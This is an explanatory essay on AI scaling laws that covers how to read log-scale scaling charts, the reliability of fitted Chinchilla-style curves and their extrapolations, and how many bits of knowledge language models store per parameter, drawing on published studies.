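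The choice of axes matters for test scores too. Ord notes that a line on a log-x chart can't stay straight, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, and that the full curve is S-shaped. If the curve is logistic, a common S-shape, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) follow a power law in compute. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, and going from 80% to 94% multiplies them by about 4 again, so both steps need about the same multiple of compute. The second gain is less than half as large in percentage points, but it cuts the share of wrong answers from 20% to 6%, which may matter more to someone who needs reliable answers.

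Ord's general point holds under either measure, since compute that grows as the 5.6th power of quality still rises very steeply. His figure of a million, however, applies only to the total loss. He also accepts that the laws are impressively smooth and long-lasting, and that the practical benefits of better models may grow much faster than the technical measures.

### What the bend in the Chinchilla curve means

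In the later Chinchilla work, Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss they could reach at each amount of compute. On log-log axes, this line curves slightly towards the horizontal. In his Forethought essay, Ord concludes from this curve that the compute needed for a given improvement grows even faster than any power law would predict.

On logarithmic axes, the curve of total loss against compute flattens as compute grows. A floor, meaning loss that no amount of compute can remove, produces this bend even if learning goes on as efficiently as before. Under the corrected fit, the excess loss above the floor still drops by 34% with every tenfold increase in compute.

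This defence is hard to test because researchers estimate the floor from the same curve whose bend it is supposed to explain. Over a limited range, a real decline in the rate of learning could look much like a higher floor. Larger training runs, or an independent estimate of the text's entropy, would help distinguish them.

A model can also keep becoming more useful as its loss line flattens. A comment on the LessWrong post *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* cites Henighan and colleagues, who retrained generative models to classify their inputs and found that the classification results kept improving even as the generative loss approached its constant.

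### Why researchers use logarithmic axes

Researchers use log-log axes mainly to test an equation, since almost any smooth falling curve looks plausible on linear axes. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, give similar reasons for epidemiologists' use of logarithmic charts. On these charts, the slope measures relative change, and a line of exponential growth bends only when the growth rate changes.

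Logarithmic axes also make small departures from a trend visible. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters has an excess loss of 0.045 nats, 40% above the 0.032 that the fit predicts. On a linear axis scaled to show the losses of models from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the point would lie above the curve by 4% of the chart's height. On a logarithmic axis of excess loss, the gap would be 14% of the height. But the gap of 0.013 nats is smaller than the standard error of the floor, so the chart alone could not show whether the model departs from the trend or the estimate of the floor is wrong.

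In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued, in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, that language models gain less and less from additional text. He compared them to a person who has absorbed 10 good economics textbooks and then reads 100 more, which would not even double that person's knowledge. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that developers had known this from the start and had used the power laws to plan their models: "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." In Gwern's view, the news would be a model that did worse than the known curve predicted. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on Gwern's site, defines diminishing returns as this kind of shortfall.

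At the time, the press was reporting that new models from several leading companies had disappointed their developers. Gwern listed possible explanations. The models might have predicted text less well than expected, or as well as expected but without doing any better on tests. Or the developers might have used only 10 times as much compute as for the previous generation, when earlier leaps had taken about 100 times as much. Only the first explanation would mean a departure from the loss curve.

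The distinction is useful, but Gwern defines "diminishing returns" in an unusual way. A model exactly on the Chinchilla curve still shows diminishing returns in the ordinary economic sense. It is clearer to keep the phrase for that sense and to call a result worse than the curve a shortfall.

In February 2026, Tremlett and Ord (2026) opened *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion where readers put objections to Ord. They said little about the horizontal axis and more about the vertical one. Ben West pointed to two OpenAI graphs showing that the company's compute and revenue had each roughly tripled every year. He suggested that if the models' value grows as fast as their cost, scaling may still be economically worthwhile even though the loss falls slowly.

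Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue. Revenue that triples whenever compute triples would follow a power law with an exponent of 1, compared with 0.05 for the loss, and he thought it very unlikely that so many market forces would combine to give such a neat number. He replied that rising revenue had more plausibly paid for the compute. Another reader, Nick Laing, objected that OpenAI had merely put two similar-looking graphs side by side without testing any hypothesis. His objection is fair, because two quantities that grow together over time may have a common cause, or either may drive the other. The graphs therefore don't measure the return on compute, but they don't refute West's suggestion either, which Ord had allowed for in his essay.

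### How well people read logarithmic charts

Many ecologists misread log-log graphs, even though logarithmic axes are common in their field. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, found at least one logarithmic axis in 22% of the papers *Ecology* published in 2015. They also surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. The survey showed graphs with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones, chosen at random. On the overall measure, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the log-log graphs. The gap was much wider on some questions, such as one with 86% correct for linear graphs and 9% for log-log graphs.

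*Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, Duncan Menge's account of the project, describes a question about whether a rabbit population or a chipmunk population changed more steeply with distance. On linear axes, most people saw that one changed more steeply over short distances and the other over longer ones. On log-log axes, most thought the rabbit population always changed less steeply, because its line had the gentler slope. A reader could make the same mistake with two scaling curves, since the curve with the larger exponent doesn't necessarily fall by more nats.

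The invitation went to about 8,000 addresses and roughly one in eight people responded, so the percentages may not hold for ecologists in general. The comparison between the axes is still fair because they were chosen at random. Menge found no differences by age, gender or career stage, and no relationship between people's confidence with logarithms and how well they understood them. A referee who helped get an early version of the paper rejected had misread a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100 metres as running from 10¹ to 10¹⁰⁰ metres.

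In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a chart of COVID-19 deaths in the United States, with a linear or logarithmic vertical axis chosen at random. They asked in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had increased more. Their regression results imply that about 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. For a similar question about an invented infection, where people couldn't rely on the news, the figures were about 92% and 10%.

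Participants also predicted what the total number of deaths would be a week later. About 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group gave a number within the likely range from a standard statistical forecast.

Romano and colleagues also report that the choice of axis changed people's views on policy, but the evidence is thinner. In the simple comparisons, the two groups hardly differed in their support for closing businesses, how long they wanted closures to last, or their willingness to wear masks. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including answers about the charts, which the axis had affected. Sevi and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians in April 2020 and found that support for confinement was the same whether people saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. They did not test whether people understood the charts, and they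 suggest that most Canadians had already made up their minds or seen both kinds.

Logarithmic axes can also help readers, depending on the task. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 Lithuanian students charts of invented case numbers in three countries. When the students read off a value, 86% were right with the linear axis and 42% with the logarithmic one. Many who saw a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 chose 500, though the correct answer was 300. But when they predicted which of two countries a third would follow, 96% were right with the logarithmic axis and 60% with the linear one. The computer science students did no better than the language students at first, though they gained more from a short lesson in reading the charts. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also reports that logarithmic axes helped people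 anticipate the course of an epidemic.

These experiments used charts of animals and infections, not of loss or test scores, so they do not show how often people misread scaling charts. But treating a logarithmic axis as linear would mislead readers of scaling charts in the same way. The midpoint of a compute axis from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations is 10²⁵, which is a tenth of the maximum. A reader who takes it for half would overestimate the compute at that point fivefold, and would badly underestimate how much more compute the second half of the axis covers than the first. Calling Bullshit's *Proportional Ink and Logarithmic Scales* reasonably advises authors to use logarithmic axes in scientific papers but to avoid them in most popular media, where many readers lack the practice to interpret them.

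### A checklist for reading a scaling chart

1. Read the numbers at both ends of each axis and turn them into factors, such as "a million times the compute for half the loss". If an axis has no numbers, ignore the steepness of the line.
2. See which axes are logarithmic. A straight line is a power law if both are, and a log-linear relation if only the horizontal one is.
3. Check whether the vertical axis shows total loss, excess loss or a test score. For excess loss, look for the value of the floor and its margin of error.
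4. Find where the measurements stop. Beyond that point the line is a forecast.
5. Before comparing two systems, make sure that their curves cover some of the same costs. A curve that has only moved left means the same results for a constant factor less. Ord considers a steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, to be a much better sign of progress.
6. If someone claims that returns are diminishing, ask whether the new result lies on the expected curve or falls short of it.
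7. Work out what the next tenfold increase would gain in nats or percentage points, and what it would cost in money.

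## How far can a fitted curve be trusted beyond its data?

A well-fitted scaling law can predict the loss of a new training run to within about 1% if the run falls inside the range of the fitted data. Beyond that range, the error depends on choices that the data barely constrain, especially the formula and its loss floor. Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, curves that agree to within about 0.01 nats on past runs can differ by a factor of 300 in the compute they imply for a lower loss.

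### How researchers fit a scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. In the third, which is typical of how researchers fit a scaling law, they looked for the five constants in L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β that best reproduced the final losses of their models.

To score a set of constants, they compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss for every run, using a measure of error called the Huber loss. It squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. A standard optimisation program called L-BFGS then adjusted the constants until the error stopped shrinking. It can stop at constants that are only better than their close neighbours, so they started it from 4,500 different combinations and kept the best result.

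Bootstrapping estimates how uncertain the constants are. Given 240 runs, a researcher draws 240 of them at random, allowing repeats, and fits the equation again. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of values for each constant, and the standard deviation of those values estimates the constant's standard error.

### What went wrong in the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues published a chart of their runs but not the underlying numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the chart to a format that lists each point's position, which gave the model's size and compute, and its colour, which gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 points and left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. When they fitted the same equation to the other 240 points, they found two faults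 in the published constants.

The first was rounding. The paper reported the data exponent β as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13% too large, or 0.34 nats instead of 0.30. Restoring the missing digits removed most of the misfit.

The second fault was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up. This made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best constants. The team has confirmed this explanation.

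The early stop also made the uncertainty seem tiny, because the bootstrap used the same faulty optimiser and the fitted constants hardly moved from their starting values. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, which is 50 times wider. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs, so reaching the published precision would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, about 600,000 in total.

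The published equation implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, whereas the other two methods supported the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The new fit also gives about 20, but it is still imprecise for larger runs. At 10²⁶ operations, the data are compatible with anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

A fitted curve can depend as much on where the optimiser starts as on where it stops. Li and colleagues fitted a curve to the recovered data points, starting the optimiser at the published constants, and got almost the same constants back. But a search from all 4,500 starting points found a better fit.

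### Curves that agree on the data and part beyond it

Suppose a researcher has measured the lowest loss at budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. The table compares four curves the researcher might fit. The curve with a floor of 1.82 is the corrected Chinchilla fit, with each budget divided between model size and training data in the best way. Two others have different floors, one two standard errors higher and the other two standard errors lower, and the last is a pure power law. The remaining constants are chosen so that all four curves pass through the same losses at 10²⁰ and 10²².

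| Compute (operations) | Floor 1.88 | Floor 1.82 | Floor 1.76 | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.553 | 2.553 | 2.553 | 2.553 |
| 10²¹ | 2.300 | 2.306 | 2.310 | 2.338 |
| 10²² | 2.141 | 2.141 | 2.141 | 2.141 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.980 | 1.960 | 1.942 | 1.795 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.917 | 1.880 | 1.846 | 1.505 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.893 | 1.845 | 1.800 | 1.262 |

At 10²¹ the pure power law is only 0.03 nats above the corrected fit. At 10²⁴ it is 0.16 nats below the corrected fit and also below the floor of 1.82. Measurements a little beyond 10²² would rule out one of the two fits.

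The three curves with floors are much harder to tell apart. At 10²¹ operations they differ by 0.01 nats, which is about as precisely as Besiroglu's team could read a loss from the chart. A higher floor goes with a larger exponent, here 0.20 instead of 0.18, and the two changes nearly cancel within the range of the data. Only runs with losses close to the floor could distinguish the curves, and those runs need the most compute. At 10²² operations, the lowest measured loss is still 0.32 nats above the floor of the corrected fit.

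Even at 10²⁶ operations, these three predictions differ by at most 0.07 nats. But a planner may need to know how much compute it takes to reach a loss of 1.90, and those estimates differ by a factor of about 300. They are 5 × 10²⁴ operations with the lowest floor, 2 × 10²⁵ with the middle one and 1.6 × 10²⁷ with the highest.

The bootstrapped standard error of the floor measures the effect of chance in the sample of runs, but not the effect of choosing to drop some runs or to use a particular formula. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five omitted runs back, their estimate of the floor rose from 1.82 to 1.89, which is more than two standard errors.

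Kaplan and colleagues recommended only 1.8 times as many tokens for ten times the compute, which makes two of their laws conflict far beyond the data they fitted. Their data law implies that this much extra text can lower the loss by at most about 5.5%, but their compute law predicts a fall of 11%. The laws begin to contrad​ict each other at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so at least one must fail by then. They warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. That point seemed remote in 2020, but it requires only about 1.5 times the compute used to train Gopher.

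### When the formula itself is wrong

The Chinchilla equation adds separate terms for parameters and data, so a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on the 404 runs of the Farseer collection. They found that a larger model helps more when it also has more text. To allow for this, they raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

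L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla equation. They fitted both formulas to the smaller runs in two sets, Farseer's and 134 of their own, then predicted the loss of runs they had held back. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

| Runs to predict | Farseer, Chinchilla formula | Farseer, coupled formula | Own runs, Chinchilla formula | Own runs, coupled formula |
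|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Larger models | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| More tokens | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Far beyond in both | 2.5% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 0.7% |

The coupled formula did better everywhere, but the last row contains only ten runs, seven from Farseer and three of the team's own. On Farseer, the two formulas performed almost equally. The percentages also make the errors seem smaller than they are. An error of 5.2% on a loss of 2 nats is 0.10 nats, while the total excess loss at the Gopher budget is only 0.16 nats.

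A curve may also change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws smoothly into one formula, an approach they took from astrophysics. With a single break it reads:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the floor, c₀ is the first slope, d is the position of the break, c₁ is the change in slope and f sets how gradual the break is. With more breaks, the formula can also describe error that falls, rises and falls again, which an ordinary power law can't. In a public benchmark, it extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, far ahead of four simpler formulas.

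Caballero's team acknowledge that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it, and its support comes mainly from the extrapolation tests. Even these tests can't detect a break that lies well beyond the data. If the slope becomes shallower by 0.05 at some budget d, with f = 1, the excess loss at 100 times d is 26% higher than it would be without the break. At a hundredth of d, it is only 0.05% higher, which is too small a difference to detect in an experiment.

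### Which runs go into the fit

Many developers train every model in a series with the same number of tokens per parameter. This is a sensible way to train, but it makes the effects of size and data hard to tell apart because both grow together. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, showed that when the two exponents are nearly equal, such runs can't reliably separate the coefficients A and B.

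If both exponents are 1/3 and every model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, an equation with A = 400 and B = 1,000 predicts the same loss at every model size as one with A = 584 and B = 500. At 200 tokens per parameter, the second equation predicts an excess loss 17% higher. A curve fitted only at 20 tokens per parameter can therefore be trusted for larger models at that ratio, but not for a model trained on far more text for its size.

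Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models and found that designs with varied ratios predicted held-out runs better in 97% of comparisons. They also derived a test for whether a design can separate the two coefficients. Thirteen of 24 published designs failed it, most of them narrowly. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily. The experiments used models of at most 77 million parameters, so the size of the benefit for large models remains uncertain.

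The range of token-to-parameter ratios in the data can even determine which ratio the fitted law recommends. When Li and colleagues refitted the law using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for large budgets came out below 18, and when they used only runs with at least 22, it came out above 22.

### Small models can tilt the whole line

Kaplan's team estimated that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann's team estimated about C^0.50. The disagreement shows how errors in a study's low-compute runs can distort its predictions for larger budgets.

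*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* started from the corrected Chinchilla equation, left embeddings out of the parameter count and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used. The exponent was 0.78 instead of about 0.5. The distortion is greatest for small models because embeddings make up a larger share of their parameters, reaching half in a model with 20 million. Five tiny models trained as a check gave exponents of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

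Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the problem by experiment. Over more than 900 training runs, they reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it step by step. On one of their two text collections, the exponent changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
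| Also count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's team used the same long warm-up for every model, and for small models it could last longer than the optimal training run. Those models needed extra tokens to finish warm-up, which made it appear best to use smaller models and more data at small compute budgets. This exaggerated how fast the optimal model size grows with compute. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

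The counting correction is the largest in the table, but it accounts for less than half of the total change. Most of the corrections matter more for small models than for large ones. An error that shrinks with scale changes the slope of the fitted line, so extending the line produces a large error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* reached a compatible result by deliberately altering the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data. The main conclusions held under sizable changes, but additive or systematic errors could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters vary with compute.

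### Predictions tested on larger models

The most impressive success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But companies have less reason to publish forecasts that fail, so this success doesn't tell us how often such long extrapolations work.

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each of several network designs, including one that adds layers partway through training. A 7.4-billion-parameter model of this kind, trained with 8 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, landed on the predicted curve.

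Testing a fit with eight times as much compute can expose some errors but not others. If the earlier example is extended from 10²² to 8 × 10²² operations, the pure power law would be 0.06 nats below the corrected fit, which a careful experiment could detect. The curves with floors of 1.76 and 1.82 would differ by only 0.007 nats.

This limits how well the test supports the team's longer forecast. At 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, they estimate that a standard transformer would need 1.8 times the compute to match the growing model. They project that this advantage will reach 2.7 times at 10²⁵ operations, which is more than 8,000 times the compute of their largest test. The projection also requires the new design to have a larger exponent, but Liu and Gore argue that design changes affect only the coefficients.

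### When fresh text runs out

The usual equations assume that a model sees each piece of text once. Training with 10²⁸ operations, the last row of the table of floors, would require about 155 trillion tokens of fresh text under the corrected fit. With only a tenth of that text, used once, the lowest loss for the same compute would be 1.855 nats instead of 1.845. With enough text, 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations would reach 1.855 nats, so the shortage would waste more than four fifths of the compute.

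Developers can train on the same text several times, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fitted a law in which repeated tokens count for less than new ones. Too much repetition also leads to overfitting, where a model learns details of its training text that don't help it predict new text. Chen and colleagues describe recent work in which larger models needed more weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, to limit overfitting. With the penalty fixed, the harm from overfitting grew as a power law in model size. A forecast that only replaces D with the total number of tokens processed would not account for these effects.

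A network's design can affect how well it learns from repeated data. Chen's team trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens and compared larger models with ones that ran the same layers several times for each token. Reusing layers matched the larger models' best loss with 2.2 times less compute, and the best number of times to run the layers rose with the compute budget. The dataset was tiny, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about repeating trillions of tokens.

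### What a sound extrapolation reports

Readers often can't check a published scaling law. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared analysis code and 17 provided the measured results or the trained models. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Most reported no meaningful validation of their law, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a law can be extended. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) adds that most fitting methods produce a single best estimate rather than a range.

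To extrapolate soundly, researchers should list every run, including any they dropped, and explain how they counted parameters and compute and how they tuned the small models. They should report the formula, the measure of error, the optimiser and its starting points. They should give the forecast as a range that reflects different loss floors and formulas, and state how many times larger the target is than the largest fitted run and what they assume about fresh text. Ideally, they should record the forecast before the large run finishes.

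The corrected Chinchilla fit predicts a loss of 1.88 nats at 10²⁶ operations, for a model with a trillion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens of fresh text. Varying the fitted loss floor within two standard errors gives predictions from 1.85 to 1.92. This range assumes that the formula is right and that the curve has no break between the fitted data and 10²⁶ operations.

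## How much knowledge can a model store per parameter?

In controlled experiments, language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after long training, and about 3.6 bits per parameter when they memorise random strings. Neither figure changes much with model size, so a model with twice as many parameters can hold about twice as much. However, the largest models in these experiments had only about half a billion parameters, and reaching 2 bits per parameter required many repetitions of each fact.

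### Turning facts into bits

A fact carries more information if it rules out more alternatives. If a person is equally likely to have attended any of 300 universities, stating which one takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits. Eight yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2⁸, or 256, options, so 300 options need slightly more than eight. A fact with two equally likely values carries 1 bit.

A model can also store part of a fact, and its loss measures the part that is missing. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 300 universities has a loss of 8.2 bits and has stored nothing about this person's university. If training raises the probability of the right university to 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit, so the model has stored 7.2 bits. Adding up the stored bits over all facts and dividing by the number of parameters gives the bits stored per parameter.

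The average loss over a whole text can't replace this sum, because most words in a sentence state no fact. In a sentence that begins "she received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at", the university's name is the first detail specific to one person.

### Two bits per parameter for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and wrote short biographies of them. They drew each person's details at random from fixed lists, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies held:

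| Detail | Equally likely values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, which adds no information because it follows from the employer. Learning which of 160 million possible names belong to a group of a million people takes about 7.3 bits per person, which brings the total for a million biographies to about 55 million bits.

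Allen-Zhu and Li used a counting argument to link this to the parameters. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states. If a model can learn any one of a huge number of random datasets, its parameters need a different state for each one. Allen-Zhu and Li also extended the argument to models that know the facts only partly, which gives a lower bound on the number of bits the parameters must hold. The argument requires random data, because a programmer could build one fixed dataset into the software without using any parameters.

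They then trained GPT-2-style models, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, until every fact had appeared 1,000 times in each model's training. Each appearance counts as one exposure, whatever the wording. The researchers used 50 sentence templates for each detail and shuffled the sentence order, so a biography rarely appeared twice in the same words.

The best models at every dataset size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly whenever it held at most 1.8 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the biographies of about 3.8 million people.

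A model might complete a familiar sentence without being able to use the fact in it. To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models extra training on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of what they had memorised, and only those at the limit of their capacity lost noticeable accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. To do this, the models needed to have seen each person's biography in varied wording. When each person had a single fixed biography, the models stored nearly as many bits but could answer almost no questions.

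### What lowers the figure

When models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The LLaMA and Mistral designs had matched GPT-2 after 1,000 exposures, but after 100, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as they did. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to the gated MLP, a type of layer that is slower to train. Their results therefore reflect how quickly a model learns facts as well as how many it can hold.

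The researchers trained the models with 16-bit numbers, then rounded every parameter to 8 bits (int8) with almost no loss of knowledge. The int8 models therefore stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a quarter of the 8 bits that each parameter could hold. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. An int4 file is half the size of an int8 file but loses almost two thirds of the knowledge, so it stores less per byte. The researchers did all the rounding after training, and suggest that training may need to account for the rounding to produce a good int4 model.

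In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which use less than 9% of their parameters at a time. Counting all the experts, capacity per parameter was lower than in models without experts by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000 exposures and 1.5 with 100. The total number of parameters is a much better guide to how much the model can store than the number used for each token, which determines the computation per token.

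The most damaging change was adding "junk" to the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, which was biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared only rarely. The table shows the capacity for useful facts, relative to training with the same 100 exposures but no junk.

| Training data | Exposures of useful facts | Relative capacity |
|---|---|---|
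| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Random junk | 100 | 1/20 |
| Random junk | 300 | 1/3 |
| Random junk | 600 | 1/1.5 |
| Random junk | 1,000 | 1/1.3 |
| Random junk, useful text marked | 100 | 1/2 |
| Random junk, useful text marked | 300 | 1 |
| Repetitive junk | 100 | 1 |

Junk data mainly slows learning, since more exposures to the useful biographies recover most of the lost capacity. Junk that repeats the same 1,000 people over and over does no harm. In the marked runs, a special token preceded every useful biography, much as "wikipedia.org" could be added before every Wikipedia article. The training data did not explain the token, but the model learned to favour the text that followed it. These results suggest that a model trained on ordinary web text, where many facts are rare, may store far less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

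### Could 7 billion parameters hold Wikipedia?

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at 16 billion, assuming 100,000 books of 160,000 words each.

The weak step is converting words to bits. The claim requires the 20.5 billion words to hold less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which the researchers believe but did not measure. Their sample biography has 54 words and, in a group of a million people, holds about 55 bits, or 1 bit per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would hold about 20 billion bits and need a model with 10 billion parameters. Real articles could be denser or more repetitive than the biographies. The estimate is plausible to within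 a factor of a few, but it also assumes that every fact appears often enough in training and that the results extend to a model 14 times larger than any they tested.

### 3.6 bits per parameter for random strings

A model can produce a passage from its training text without having memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can do arithmetic could answer correctly even if it had never seen the question.

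Compression offers a way to separate memorisation from generalisation. A program can use a model's probabilities to compress text, and the better the model predicts a passage, the fewer bits the compressed passage takes. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits with a reference model that has learned the general patterns of the language but not this passage. If it takes 60 bits with the model being tested, that model has memorised 40 bits of the passage.

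To measure total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on data with no patterns to learn, so the models could not generalise. The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each training string consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704.

As the researchers added strings, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off. The plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings.

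Doubling the training precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount stored from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, an increase of only 9%, although the parameters take up twice as much memory. Like the int8 result, this suggests that most of the bits in a 16-bit parameter store no knowledge.

### What happens when real text fills the model

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, after removing all duplicates. The models memorised more as the researchers added text, until the text held more information than a model could store. Memorisation then began to fall, and the model got better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left for separate passages has to save space by storing what the passages have in common.

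Memorisation here means predicting a passage better than the reference model does, and in this experiment the reference was a stronger model trained on far more text. As the small model moves from particular passages to general patterns, less of what it has stored counts as memorisation, so the fall in memorisation doesn't mean that the parameters hold less information.

Some passages stayed memorised even in a model that had reached its storage capacity, especially those with rare words. One 20-million-parameter model, trained mostly on English, could reproduce a whole passage of Japanese from a single token.

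Modern models are normally filled to capacity. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 training tokens.

Facts and general skills appear to draw on the same limited capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) taught small models a set of facts together with a task such as judging whether a product review is positive. The models recalled fewer facts and did slightly worse at the task than when they learned each alone.

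### Why 2 and 3.6 can both be right

The two experiments differ in the data, the amount of training and what the researchers counted. Every token in a random string counts towards the total. A model trained on biographies must also learn English sentences and connect each detail to the right person, but Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and details, so some of its capacity goes to things they leave out of the total.

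Morris and colleagues also trained their models for much longer on each item. Each run processed about 2 billion strings, so a model learning 36,000 strings trained on each one about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. Neither team trained the same model on both kinds of data, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to training. Both figures are lower bounds on what a network could hold, because a better training method might store more in the same parameters.

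The figure of 2 bits per parameter is more relevant for a rough estimate of factual knowledge, since it refers to facts a model can use to answer questions. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is closer to an upper limit on all the information a model can store about its training data.

### How large a model would memorise Wikidata?

Lu and colleagues measured capacity in facts rather than bits. Most of the facts came from a table of real companies, which listed details such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts from which it could recall at least 95% exactly. For models with 30 million to 500 million parameters, capacity rose linearly with size. A line fitted to the smaller models predicted the capacity of the largest, which was about eight times their size.

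They found a similar linear relationship for Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. Extrapolating from it, they estimated that a model would need about a trillion non-embedding parameters, or about 67 per fact, to memorise the whole database in 100 passes through the data.

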